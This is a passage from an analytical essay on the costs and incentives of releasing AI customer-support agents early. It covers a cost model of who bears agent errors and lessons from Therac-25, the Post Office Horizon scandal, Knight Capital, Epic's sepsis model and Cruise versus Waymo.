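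OpenAI's tests of Operator partly support this view. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors, eight of which the user could reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those cases, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from large numbers of emails, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

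Most of the errors were easy to fix, but five serious ones in 100 tasks is still a lot. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. OpenAI estimates that asking for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. Over a million tasks, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 serious errors, or 5,000 after a 90% reduction. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the emails they do misdirect are just as hard to recall.

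The medication reminder also shows that a trivial error can do serious harm. Correcting the date takes seconds, but somebody has to notice the error before the patient misses a dose. Many errors can be reversed only for a limited time, so slow detection can make a small error serious and permanent. A company can reinstate a wrongly cancelled booking only until someone else takes the seat, and it can withdraw wrong advice only until the customer acts on it.

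A refund also falls short when the loss is much bigger than the transaction. A phone company that wrongly cuts off a customer over a $50 bill can return the $50, but the customer may have missed a call about a job. A few losses of this kind can outweigh all the others. If 99 errors cost $10 each and one costs $10,000, that one error accounts for 91% of the damage. This is why Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately.

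Finally, a company can only refund the customers it can identify. An agent can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a mistaken employee misleads only the customers they deal with. Suppose 10,000 customers asked the phone company's agent about cancellation fees, and it misled 200 of them, who lost $30 each. Refunding the 200 would cost $6,000, but finding them would cost $15,000 if an employee paid $30 an hour spent three minutes reading each conversation. Software could do most of the reading for much less, provided the company has kept the conversations. If it hasn't, it can offer $30 to all 10,000 customers, which would cost up to $300,000, or wait for complaints, in which case most of the 200 will probably get nothing.

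## Why do companies release early, and when might they be right?

A company that never looks for the customers its agent misled doesn't have to repay them. It keeps what it saved on staff, and the customers bear the losses. Early release can therefore look better to the company than it is for society as a whole. Many companies are also under pressure to move fast.

### Pressure from executives and rivals

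Human customer service is expensive, partly because employees keep leaving. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) cites industry estimates that 60% of contact centre workers leave each year and that replacing each one costs US companies $10,000 to $20,000. At those rates, a centre with 100 employees would spend $600,000 to $1.2 million a year on replacing workers. An AI agent could cut this cost as well as wages.

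Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in the autumn of 2025, and 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. This isn't necessarily pressure to release an agent too soon, since a manager could respond by introducing an assistant that drafts replies for employees. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) describes the executives as wanting more satisfied customers as well as greater efficiency. But wrong answers often go unrecorded, while savings appear in the next quarter's accounts.

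In the same Gartner (2026) survey, 80% of the leaders felt pressure to change their workforce. While 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027, far more (85%) were giving their employees wider duties. A planned layoff can create a deadline for releasing an agent. A manager who has promised to cut 50 jobs by March has a reason to release it in February, whatever the test results. Gartner also found that AI spending was growing much faster than service budgets, so she may need the savings to pay for the agent.

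The survey asked about executives, who answer to boards and investors. There is less evidence about boards and investors, but an announcement like Klarna's might impress them. After a single month, the company said its assistant would add $40 million to the year's profit. When a rival publishes a number like that, a chief executive can expect her board to ask why her company doesn't have a similar one.

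Competition can push even careful companies to release early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that industries have often raced to cut safety when companies could shift the costs of accidents onto others. Customers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, so they don't reward the careful company. If one phone company automates its service and lowers its prices, a rival that spends another six months on testing may lose customers because they can compare prices but not error rates.

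### Who pays for the errors

A company can profit from releasing an agent even when the agent's errors cost customers more than the company saves. Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration and not as estimates, that automation saves the company $5 per contact. The agent gets 1% of contacts wrong and each error costs the customer $1,000, so the expected harm is $10 per contact. Because many customers never notice the error or never claim, the company pays for only 30% of the harm, or $3 per contact. It therefore gains $2 per contact and releases the agent. Customers bear the other $7, so the company and its customers together lose $5 per contact.

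Let s be the saving per contact, p the error rate, L the loss per error and r the share of the harm that returns to the company. The company gains from release if

$$s > r\,p\,L$$

but the company and its customers together gain only if

$$s > p\,L$$

With the figures above, release benefits the company at any error rate below about 1.7%, but it benefits everyone combined only below 0.5%. Better testing alone won't prevent harmful releases between those two rates, because a company that knows its exact error rate and calculates correctly will still release an agent that does more harm than good.

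The size of the loss matters just as much. If each error costs $40, the expected harm is only 40 cents per contact, and release is a clear gain overall even if the company never repays anyone.

The table shows how liability, reputation and detection change the $1,000 case. All amounts are per contact, if the company releases the agent.

| Case | Company | Customers | Everyone together | Does the company release? |
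|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | +$2.00 | −$7.00 | −$5.00 | Yes |
| Liability: the company pays for 60% of the harm | −$1.00 | −$4.00 | −$5.00 | No |
| Reputation: half of the harmed customers leave | −$1.00 | −$7.00 | −$5.00, counting $3.00 that rivals gain | No |
| Detection: the company catches 80% of errors in time | +$3.80 | −$1.40 | +$2.40 | Yes |

Liability stops the release once the company has to pay for more than half of the harm. But even when the law entitles customers to their full losses, some may not claim. If only one harmed customer in ten does, the company pays for just 10% of the harm and gains $4 per contact.

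The reputation case assumes that each customer who leaves would have brought the company $600 in profit, which adds $3 to the cost of each contact. Narayanan and Kapoor think this sort of punishment works in the self-driving car industry. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence. But customer service errors are easier to hide than car crashes, because even a customer who pays a misquoted cancellation fee usually doesn't notice the mistake.

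Of the three changes, only detection makes the release itself worthwhile. Suppose monitoring and repairs cost 60 cents per contact, and the company catches 80% of errors before the customer loses anything. The remaining harm is $2, of which the company pays 60 cents, so its own gain rises from $2 to $3.80.

However, the company has a reason to buy the monitoring only if it pays for enough of the harm. If it paid for only 5% of the harm, it would gain $4.50 without monitoring and $4.30 with it. It can have even less reason to look for errors it can no longer reverse. If it has to compensate every harmed customer it finds, each of these errors costs it $1,000 if discovered and nothing otherwise.

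### The case for releasing early

Employees make mistakes and customers can benefit from automation, but the model so far has left out both. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee and still didn't learn the right rule. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, workers failed to resolve 18% of their chats before they had any help from AI.

Suppose an agent saves $5 per contact but makes a $1,000 error in 1% of contacts. If employees make the same error in 0.6% of contacts, the agent adds $4 of harm per contact, so releasing it is a net gain. If the agent makes fewer errors than the employees, delaying its release harms people. For example, if a company handles 100,000 contacts a month, and its employees err in 1% of them while its agent would err in 0.5%, each month of delay causes 500 avoidable errors.

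Customers also get help when no employee is working, which matters a lot if their card stops working abroad at three in the morning. Gartner (2026) found that half of customers find dealing with companies easier when the companies use generative AI. If an agent saves each customer 20 minutes on hold, and customers value their time at $18 an hour, the saving is worth $6 per contact. In the starting case, this alone would turn the overall loss of $5 into a gain of $1, although the one customer in 100 who loses $1,000 would still be much worse off.

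Another argument is that some failures appear only in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records used for testing included that information, but it isn't available when a doctor still needs the warning. They also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for so long.

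These examples support real-world trials more than early release to the public. A few testers could have had a long conversation with the Bing chatbot in an afternoon, before its public release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend measuring whether an application is useful by trying it with professionals in realistic situations. For a support agent, that could mean having employees check its replies before customers see them.

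How much a company needs real customers to improve its agent also depends on how good simulated customers become. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, asks whether training in games and simulations might carry over to messier work, and Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view. Simulated customers are improving, and the more closely they resemble real ones, the harder it is to justify training agents on people who came for help.

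AI developers make a broader version of the argument that companies learn from early release. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect a sudden jump to very powerful AI but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in real use. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and argues that it also gives society time to adapt.

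OpenAI's argument that developers learn from release suits its business, since it sells access to its models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A developer that studies a very large number of conversations and can retrain its model is well placed to learn this way, unlike a shop that buys a finished agent and has nobody reading the chats. OpenAI also accepts limits on release, and may restrict a system to trusted users or a constrained environment if the risks grow too large.

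### Does slow adoption give companies time to learn?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations must change how they work before they benefit. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Support agents give each side some evidence, since many more companies have adopted them within a year but few seem to have them working at scale.

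However, slow adoption across the economy does little for one company's customers. A bank can replace its phone menu with an agent overnight, leaving its customers no chance to adopt the agent gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that companies will mostly keep AI under control out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. But in the cost model, an agent can make far too many errors for its customers and still be good business for a company that pays for only 30% of them. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, and want regulation to make companies bear such costs. They also think customer service errors are costly enough that letting agents learn from real experience is "not straightforward", even though the stakes are much lower than in driving.

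### What happened when AI helped the employees

A company can also use AI in customer service without letting it talk to customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The chats were often difficult and lasted about 40 minutes. An AI assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

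The company started with a trial of about 50 workers in August 2020, in which chance decided who got the assistant. It then extended access over the autumn and winter. Training places were scarce, so members of the same team got the assistant at different times, and the researchers could compare workers who had it with colleagues who didn't. They estimated

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

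where y is the number of issues that worker i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ allows for anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season, α for how productive the worker usually is, and X for how long they have been in the job. AI equals 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before that, so β measures its effect, provided that the groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. The last term, ε, is whatever remains unexplained.

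With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour, a gain of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of workers gained the most, at 36%. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customer satisfaction hardly changed on average, and fewer of the newer workers quit. The most skilled workers were no more productive overall, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

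The 15% is the effect of a person and a model working together, so it supports giving AI to employees much more directly than it supports replacing them. The workers followed only 38% of the suggestions. They may have passed over some good ones because they preferred their own wording, but nobody knows how customers would have fared if the software had sent every suggestion itself. The software also made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and left those to the workers.

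Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, so replacing staff may work far better today than in 2020. But a company that wants to replace staff needs evidence from an agent that works alone. It also shouldn't assume human review will always catch the errors. The best workers in the study followed the AI's suggestions more and more over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped.

The cost model suggests why companies might prefer to replace staff anyway. An assistant that helps staff resolve 15% more issues per hour cuts the labour cost of each issue by about 13%. If a contact costs $10 in labour, the assistant saves $1.30 before the price of the software, and the study found no loss of quality on average. With the starting figures, full automation earns the company $2 but loses $5 overall, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will choose automation. If it had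 to pay for 60% of the harm, it would choose the assistant.

### When a company learns from release

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that real-world testing is the main way to find errors hidden in the cars' software, but that without regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. Learning from real-world use justifies releasing an AI agent early only if the company sees the failures, customers can get away from the agent, and the company limits how many customers are exposed to it.

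New York City's chatbot had been in public use for about five months when reporters exposed its wrong answers. Those months of use had not led the city to fix the problem. The reporters found it by asking test questions that the city could have asked before launch.

Even when one company learns something, others may not. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, describes how aviation turns one airline's serious failure into mandatory changes for all the others. AI support agents don't seem to have a comparable system, so ten shops may each discover the same refund error at their own customers' expense. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and that privacy concerns discourage sharing data, so companies may have to learn some lessons separately.

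A shopper who dislikes a shop's agent can shop elsewhere, but someone disputing a bank charge can't take the dispute to another bank, and New York's business owners couldn't ask another city about New York's rules. These customers can avoid the agent only by reaching an employee. Their requests for one are also useful evidence that the agent is failing, which a company loses if it hides the option to ask. Cotra notes that people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix a system's faults. Some will agree if the company asks them, especially if an employee is available to help.

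A company can often learn what it needs from far fewer customers than it would like the agent to serve. By the rule of three, a company that reviews 300 conversations will very probably see at least one error from an agent that gets 1% of them wrong. If each error costs a customer $1,000, those conversations would cost customers about $3,000 in total. Opening the agent to 100,000 customers would cost them about $1 million and reveal little more about that particular error. Finding rarer errors does take more conversations, but a company can look for them by releasing the agent in stages, and can leave payments and cancellations to human staff until the later stages.

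## What do earlier technologies released before maturity teach?

A company that starts with a few hundred conversations can still change its agent cheaply, but it doesn't yet know much about how the agent fails. By the time it does, it may have let its phone staff go and promised the savings to investors. David Collingridge, a professor at the University of Aston in England, described this problem in 1980, and scholars call it the Collingridge dilemma. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

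One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities depended on driving. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, partly blames the groups that form around a technology and want to keep it. For a support agent, these might include the vendor and the manager whose budget depends on the savings.

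Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, advised people to make reversible decisions and to keep the ability to correct a technology after it had spread. Five cases show what happened when companies released systems without that ability, or had it and didn't use it. The cases differ in what nobody had tested, how people discovered the harm, how long it lasted and what no one could restore.

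### A radiation machine without its old safeguards

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

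To produce X-rays, the Therac-25 needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as for electron treatment, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. If the strong beam came on while the filter was not in place, the patient got an enormous dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware.

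One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from code for older machines. AECL seems to have done little testing of the software by itself. Its quality manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason.

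The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without the magnets that spread it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. The woman eventually lost a breast and the use of her arm.

Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time it paused. Operators normally did this because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of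 100,000.

That claim also caused harm, because hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, trusted the modified machine. When a patient there developed a striped burn in December, they looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986 AECL wrote to them that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases, though it had known about the Hamilton case for months.

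Two men in Tyler, Texas, received fatal radiation overdoses in March and April 1986. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had the operator repeat exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him he had to type fast.

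A sixth overdose followed in January 1987, again in Yakima. The next month, US and Canadian regulators advised against routine use of the machine, and the advice stood until August. AECL also had to add hardware safeguards. The overdoses had continued for more than 19 months, partly because nobody connected them. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and hospitals learned of each other's accidents mostly by word of mouth. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond.

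### The Post Office's word against its postmasters

The UK's Post Office, which contracts postmasters to run branches, began installing its Horizon accounting system in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew then that the software could show losses that had never happened. Some Post Office employees also knew this at some point, or should have known.

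Postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. The Post Office in effect maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. It made postmasters cover any money the data showed as missing and prosecuted many of them in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013. Across the UK, courts probably convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. By June 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

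The Post Office's response to a shortfall could also produce apparent proof that the loss was real. A suspended postmaster who wanted the branch back usually had to accept liability. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. Anyone at the Post Office who trusted the software must have taken each repayment and guilty plea as confirmation that it was right.

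The postmasters formed an organisation in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued together. In 2019, about twenty years after the first installations, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. A single postmaster with an unexplained shortfall had looked like a thief or a poor bookkeeper, and the software came into doubt only after hundreds of them challenged it with the support of lawyers and members of parliament.

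Compensation can return money, but some victims had been in prison, and some had died before their convictions were quashed. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not establish the cause of these deaths but considers a connection a real possibility. Payment has also been slow. More than five years after the court case ended, Williams was still recommending changes to the schemes, including free legal advice for claimants who had to choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment.

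The inquiry has so far published only its volume on the victims and their compensation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), its chair wrote in July that the other five, which will set out the evidence on who knew what and when, were still months away. Post offices still use a version of Horizon. Williams first assumed that this version was much more robust than its predecessors, but evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters has made him less sure.

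### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, explains how this happened in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

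The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was preparing it for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To mark orders for the new scheme, Knight reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

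Power Peg originally used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

When trading began, the signal triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

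Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up after the opening, but the monitoring software could not stop the orders, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

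While looking for the cause, Knight's technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the signal that switched it on, so these servers also began sending out orders without end.

Restoring an earlier version of a support agent is similarly unsafe if that version is no longer compatible with the systems it uses. Suppose a shop changes its refund tool to take amounts in dollars instead of cents, and updates the agent to match. A week later the new agent misbehaves, and the shop restores the old one without changing the refund tool back. The old agent requests 4,500, meaning cents, for a $45 kettle, and the customer receives $4,500.

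Knight had installed the code on a few servers a day, but this didn't help because the exchange's scheme started only on 1 August. Until then, Knight could not see how the servers would handle the scheme's orders. Knight had also learned little from an earlier accident. In October 2011 it lost almost $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, much less than the August failure had cost Knight.

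### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic released a sepsis tool that treated doctors' own antibiotic orders as a warning sign, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Hospitals often start using such tools without first checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

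In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model's discrimination, its ability to give sepsis patients higher risk scores than other patients, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alarm setting the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

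Epic and the researchers who evaluated its sepsis prediction tool were partly measuring different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, a definition he calls "imprecise" and not the one that matters to patients. A vendor of support agents can likewise publish a correct success rate that is of little use to its customers if it counts every closed chat as a success.

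The model's accuracy also depended on where it was used. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital that switched the model on without running its own test could not know how accurate it would be there.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which it trains on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It performed clearly better than the old version, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But most of its alarms were still false. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The alarm threshold needed to catch that share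 ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy the setting used at another.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. Doctors may well have recognised many of these patients without help, since they were already so ill on arrival.

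By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. No one seems to know how many patients the missed cases harmed, since doctors also look for sepsis themselves. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

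### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, was expanding quickly into other cities. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

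Cruise's software failed to recognise that a person was under the car, so the car pulled over, as it usually should after a collision, and dragged the person along. Cruise made matters worse for itself by leaving the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and it later admitted that the report was false. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and the company halted its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

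Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took longer to expand. In February 2023, it announced that it had completed its first million miles without a human driver, with two collisions serious enough for a police report (Waymo, 2023). According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The company has since reported driving more than 4 million miles a week.

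By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Over the whole distance, this means about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but US regulators require it to report its crashes, so outside researchers can check the figures. The estimates for human drivers are less certain because many people never report a crash, and Waymo has to correct its injury figure for this. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too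 rare for a firm comparison. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected even over this distance.

Waymo's record shows that a company can start slowly and still reach a very large scale. It doesn't prove that the slow start made the cars safe, because Waymo may have had better technology. Two companies are too few to separate the effects of technology and pace.

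### The five cases side by side

| Case | What was untested | How the harm came to light | How long it lasted | What no one could restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software that had taken over from hardware safeguards | A hospital physicist reproduced the fault | 19 months | At least two lives, the use of limbs |
| Horizon | Whether missing money was really missing | Postmasters organised and sued | About 20 years until the court rulings | Time in prison, victims who died |
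| Knight Capital | Old code that could still run | Staff saw unwanted shares pile up | 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Accuracy at most of the hospitals that used it | University researchers tested it | 3 years until the 2021 study, and longer at many hospitals | Hours of treatment for an unknown number of patients |
| Cruise (Waymo had no comparable withdrawal) | How the car would respond to a person underneath it | An accident on a public street | 3 weeks until the suspension | The pedestrian's health, Cruise's business |

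Knight, which bore most of the losses, noticed its problem within minutes. Where the losses fell on patients or postmasters, people outside the company had to find or prove the fault, which took months in one case and decades in another. This pattern fits the concern that a company has little reason to search for errors that mostly harm others. But five cases can't establish a rule, and Knight may have noticed quickly because a few billion dollars of unwanted shares are hard to overlook. The explanation also has limits, since Knight had every financial reason to prevent such an accident and still had no one check the eighth server.

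The cases also only partly fit Collingridge's dilemma, which assumes that people can't know a technology's effects early on. Some Fujitsu employees knew about Horizon's false losses before its release, and the first burned patient told AECL's customers what had happened while she was still in the treatment room. Much of the harm occurred after someone had the necessary information but before anyone with authority believed it. This is encouraging in one way, because a company can choose to listen to people who know about a problem, even if it couldn't have foreseen the problem itself.

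### Remembered disasters and forgotten successes

These five cases can't show how likely an early release is to end in disaster, because people remember them for having gone badly. Governments don't hold inquiries into accounting systems that work, and many companies must have released poorly tested software over the same decades without doing lasting harm.

Disasters are also weak evidence about causes. The SEC was surely right that a simple double-check could have caught the mistake at Knight. But many firms that skip such checks never appear in an SEC order, so an investigator who studies only disasters will often find skipped checks and may overrate their importance.

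We can learn more from a disaster by comparing it with a similar case that ended well. After the deaths in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same software error in the older Therac-20. At his centre, it had been blowing fuses whenever new students practised on the machine and made unusual typing mistakes. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the error was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but both had the error, and only the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits, burned people. This comparison is probably the best evidence in these five histories that a particular safeguard works.

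Some technologies also appear safe only because they haven't failed yet. The clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose. By the rule of three, 500 treatments without an accident are still compatible with an accident rate as high as 0.6%. A deployer whose agent has run for a month without a complaint knows even less, because customers may not notice an agent's mistakes the way a patient notices a radiation burn.

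### Errors that rarely kill

A support agent that quotes the wrong cancellation fee won't physically injure anyone. That is a good reason to accept less evidence before releasing most customer service agents than a hospital should demand before using a radiation machine.

Horizon shows where this reasoning can go wrong, because the harm from a wrong record depends on how the company and others act on it. Horizon was an accounting program, and no engineer would have classed it with a radiation machine. Its errors were in bookkeeping, sometimes for only tens or hundreds of pounds, but they ruined people because the Post Office treated them as proof of theft.

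Few companies prosecute their customers, however, and most customers can go elsewhere, whereas postmasters had often put their livelihoods into their branches. The comparison with Horizon is therefore much closer for a bank that closes accounts for suspected fraud than for an ordinary retailer.

Milder harm is also easier to miss. The overdoses left burns that doctors could examine, and one hospital had a physicist who was willing to spend days on the problem. Even so, finding the cause took ten months from the first accident. Nobody is likely to investigate that thoroughly when a customer loses $30.

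### Software that changes in minutes

AECL needed about a year and five revisions to settle its plan for correcting the Therac-25. A company can change an agent's instructions in minutes, without sending an engineer to every customer. It can also switch the agent off, as several operators of public chatbots have done. This weakens Collingridge's claim that late changes are expensive, at least for the software itself, though rehiring the people the agent replaced takes longer.

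But software was at the centre of all five cases, and the ability to change it quickly helped less than one might hope. Knight's technicians changed their software during the 45 minutes and increased the losses. Epic had a better sepsis model ready in 2022, but nearly three years later more than 100 organisations had not switched. A company has to accept that a fault exists before it will correct it, and the Post Office kept denying Horizon's faults even though Fujitsu supplied two further versions.

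A quick correction can also be wrong. AECL's changes to the switch in 1985 probably had nothing to do with the real cause, but they convinced the hospital in Yakima that its machine was safe. Leveson and Turner write that fixing each software error as it turned up did not make the Therac-25 safe, because complex software will always contain another error. A deployer that adds a line to its agent's instructions after every complaint will probably not make the agent safe either. A new line about refunds may even change how a language model answers questions about exchanges, so each correction needs a new round of tests.

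Language models' errors are harder to reproduce on demand than those of the older software. Once Hager had practised typing fast enough, he could produce the Therac-25's error whenever he wanted, and AECL could no longer deny it. An agent may give one customer a false refund deadline and then answer the same question correctly ten times in a row, so only a record of the original conversation can settle what it said. A company that can't repeat the error and concludes that the customer must have misunderstood is making AECL's mistake, though it has more reason to.

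### Lessons that survive the comparison

The best-supported lesson is to keep a safeguard that doesn't depend on the software it guards. On the Therac-20, this was a protective circuit. For a support agent, it could be a payment system that blocks any refund above the price of the order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. A limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions has the same weakness.

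Someone also has to collect the complaints and be free to conclude that the system is at fault. AECL told worried hospitals that it knew of no other accidents, which gave each hospital a reason to doubt its own patient. The same could easily happen with AI support agents, because one vendor may serve hundreds of shops. A shop that hears from a single misled customer will probably suspect a misunderstanding. If twenty shops report the same problem, the vendor can see the pattern, but the other shops will learn of it only if the vendor tells them. Leveson and Turner suggest that governments might require manufacturers to give users this kind of information, since a company that is the only one to volunteer it may fear losing business.

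Warnings need the same attention. The Therac-25's operators had seen so many harmless malfunctions that they simply pressed the key to continue, and Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. Nurses and doctors face a milder version of this problem when at least three out of four sepsis alarms are false. A deployer whose agent flags every doubtful conversation may end up with a list that nobody reads. It would do better to flag fewer and name the employee who has to act on each.

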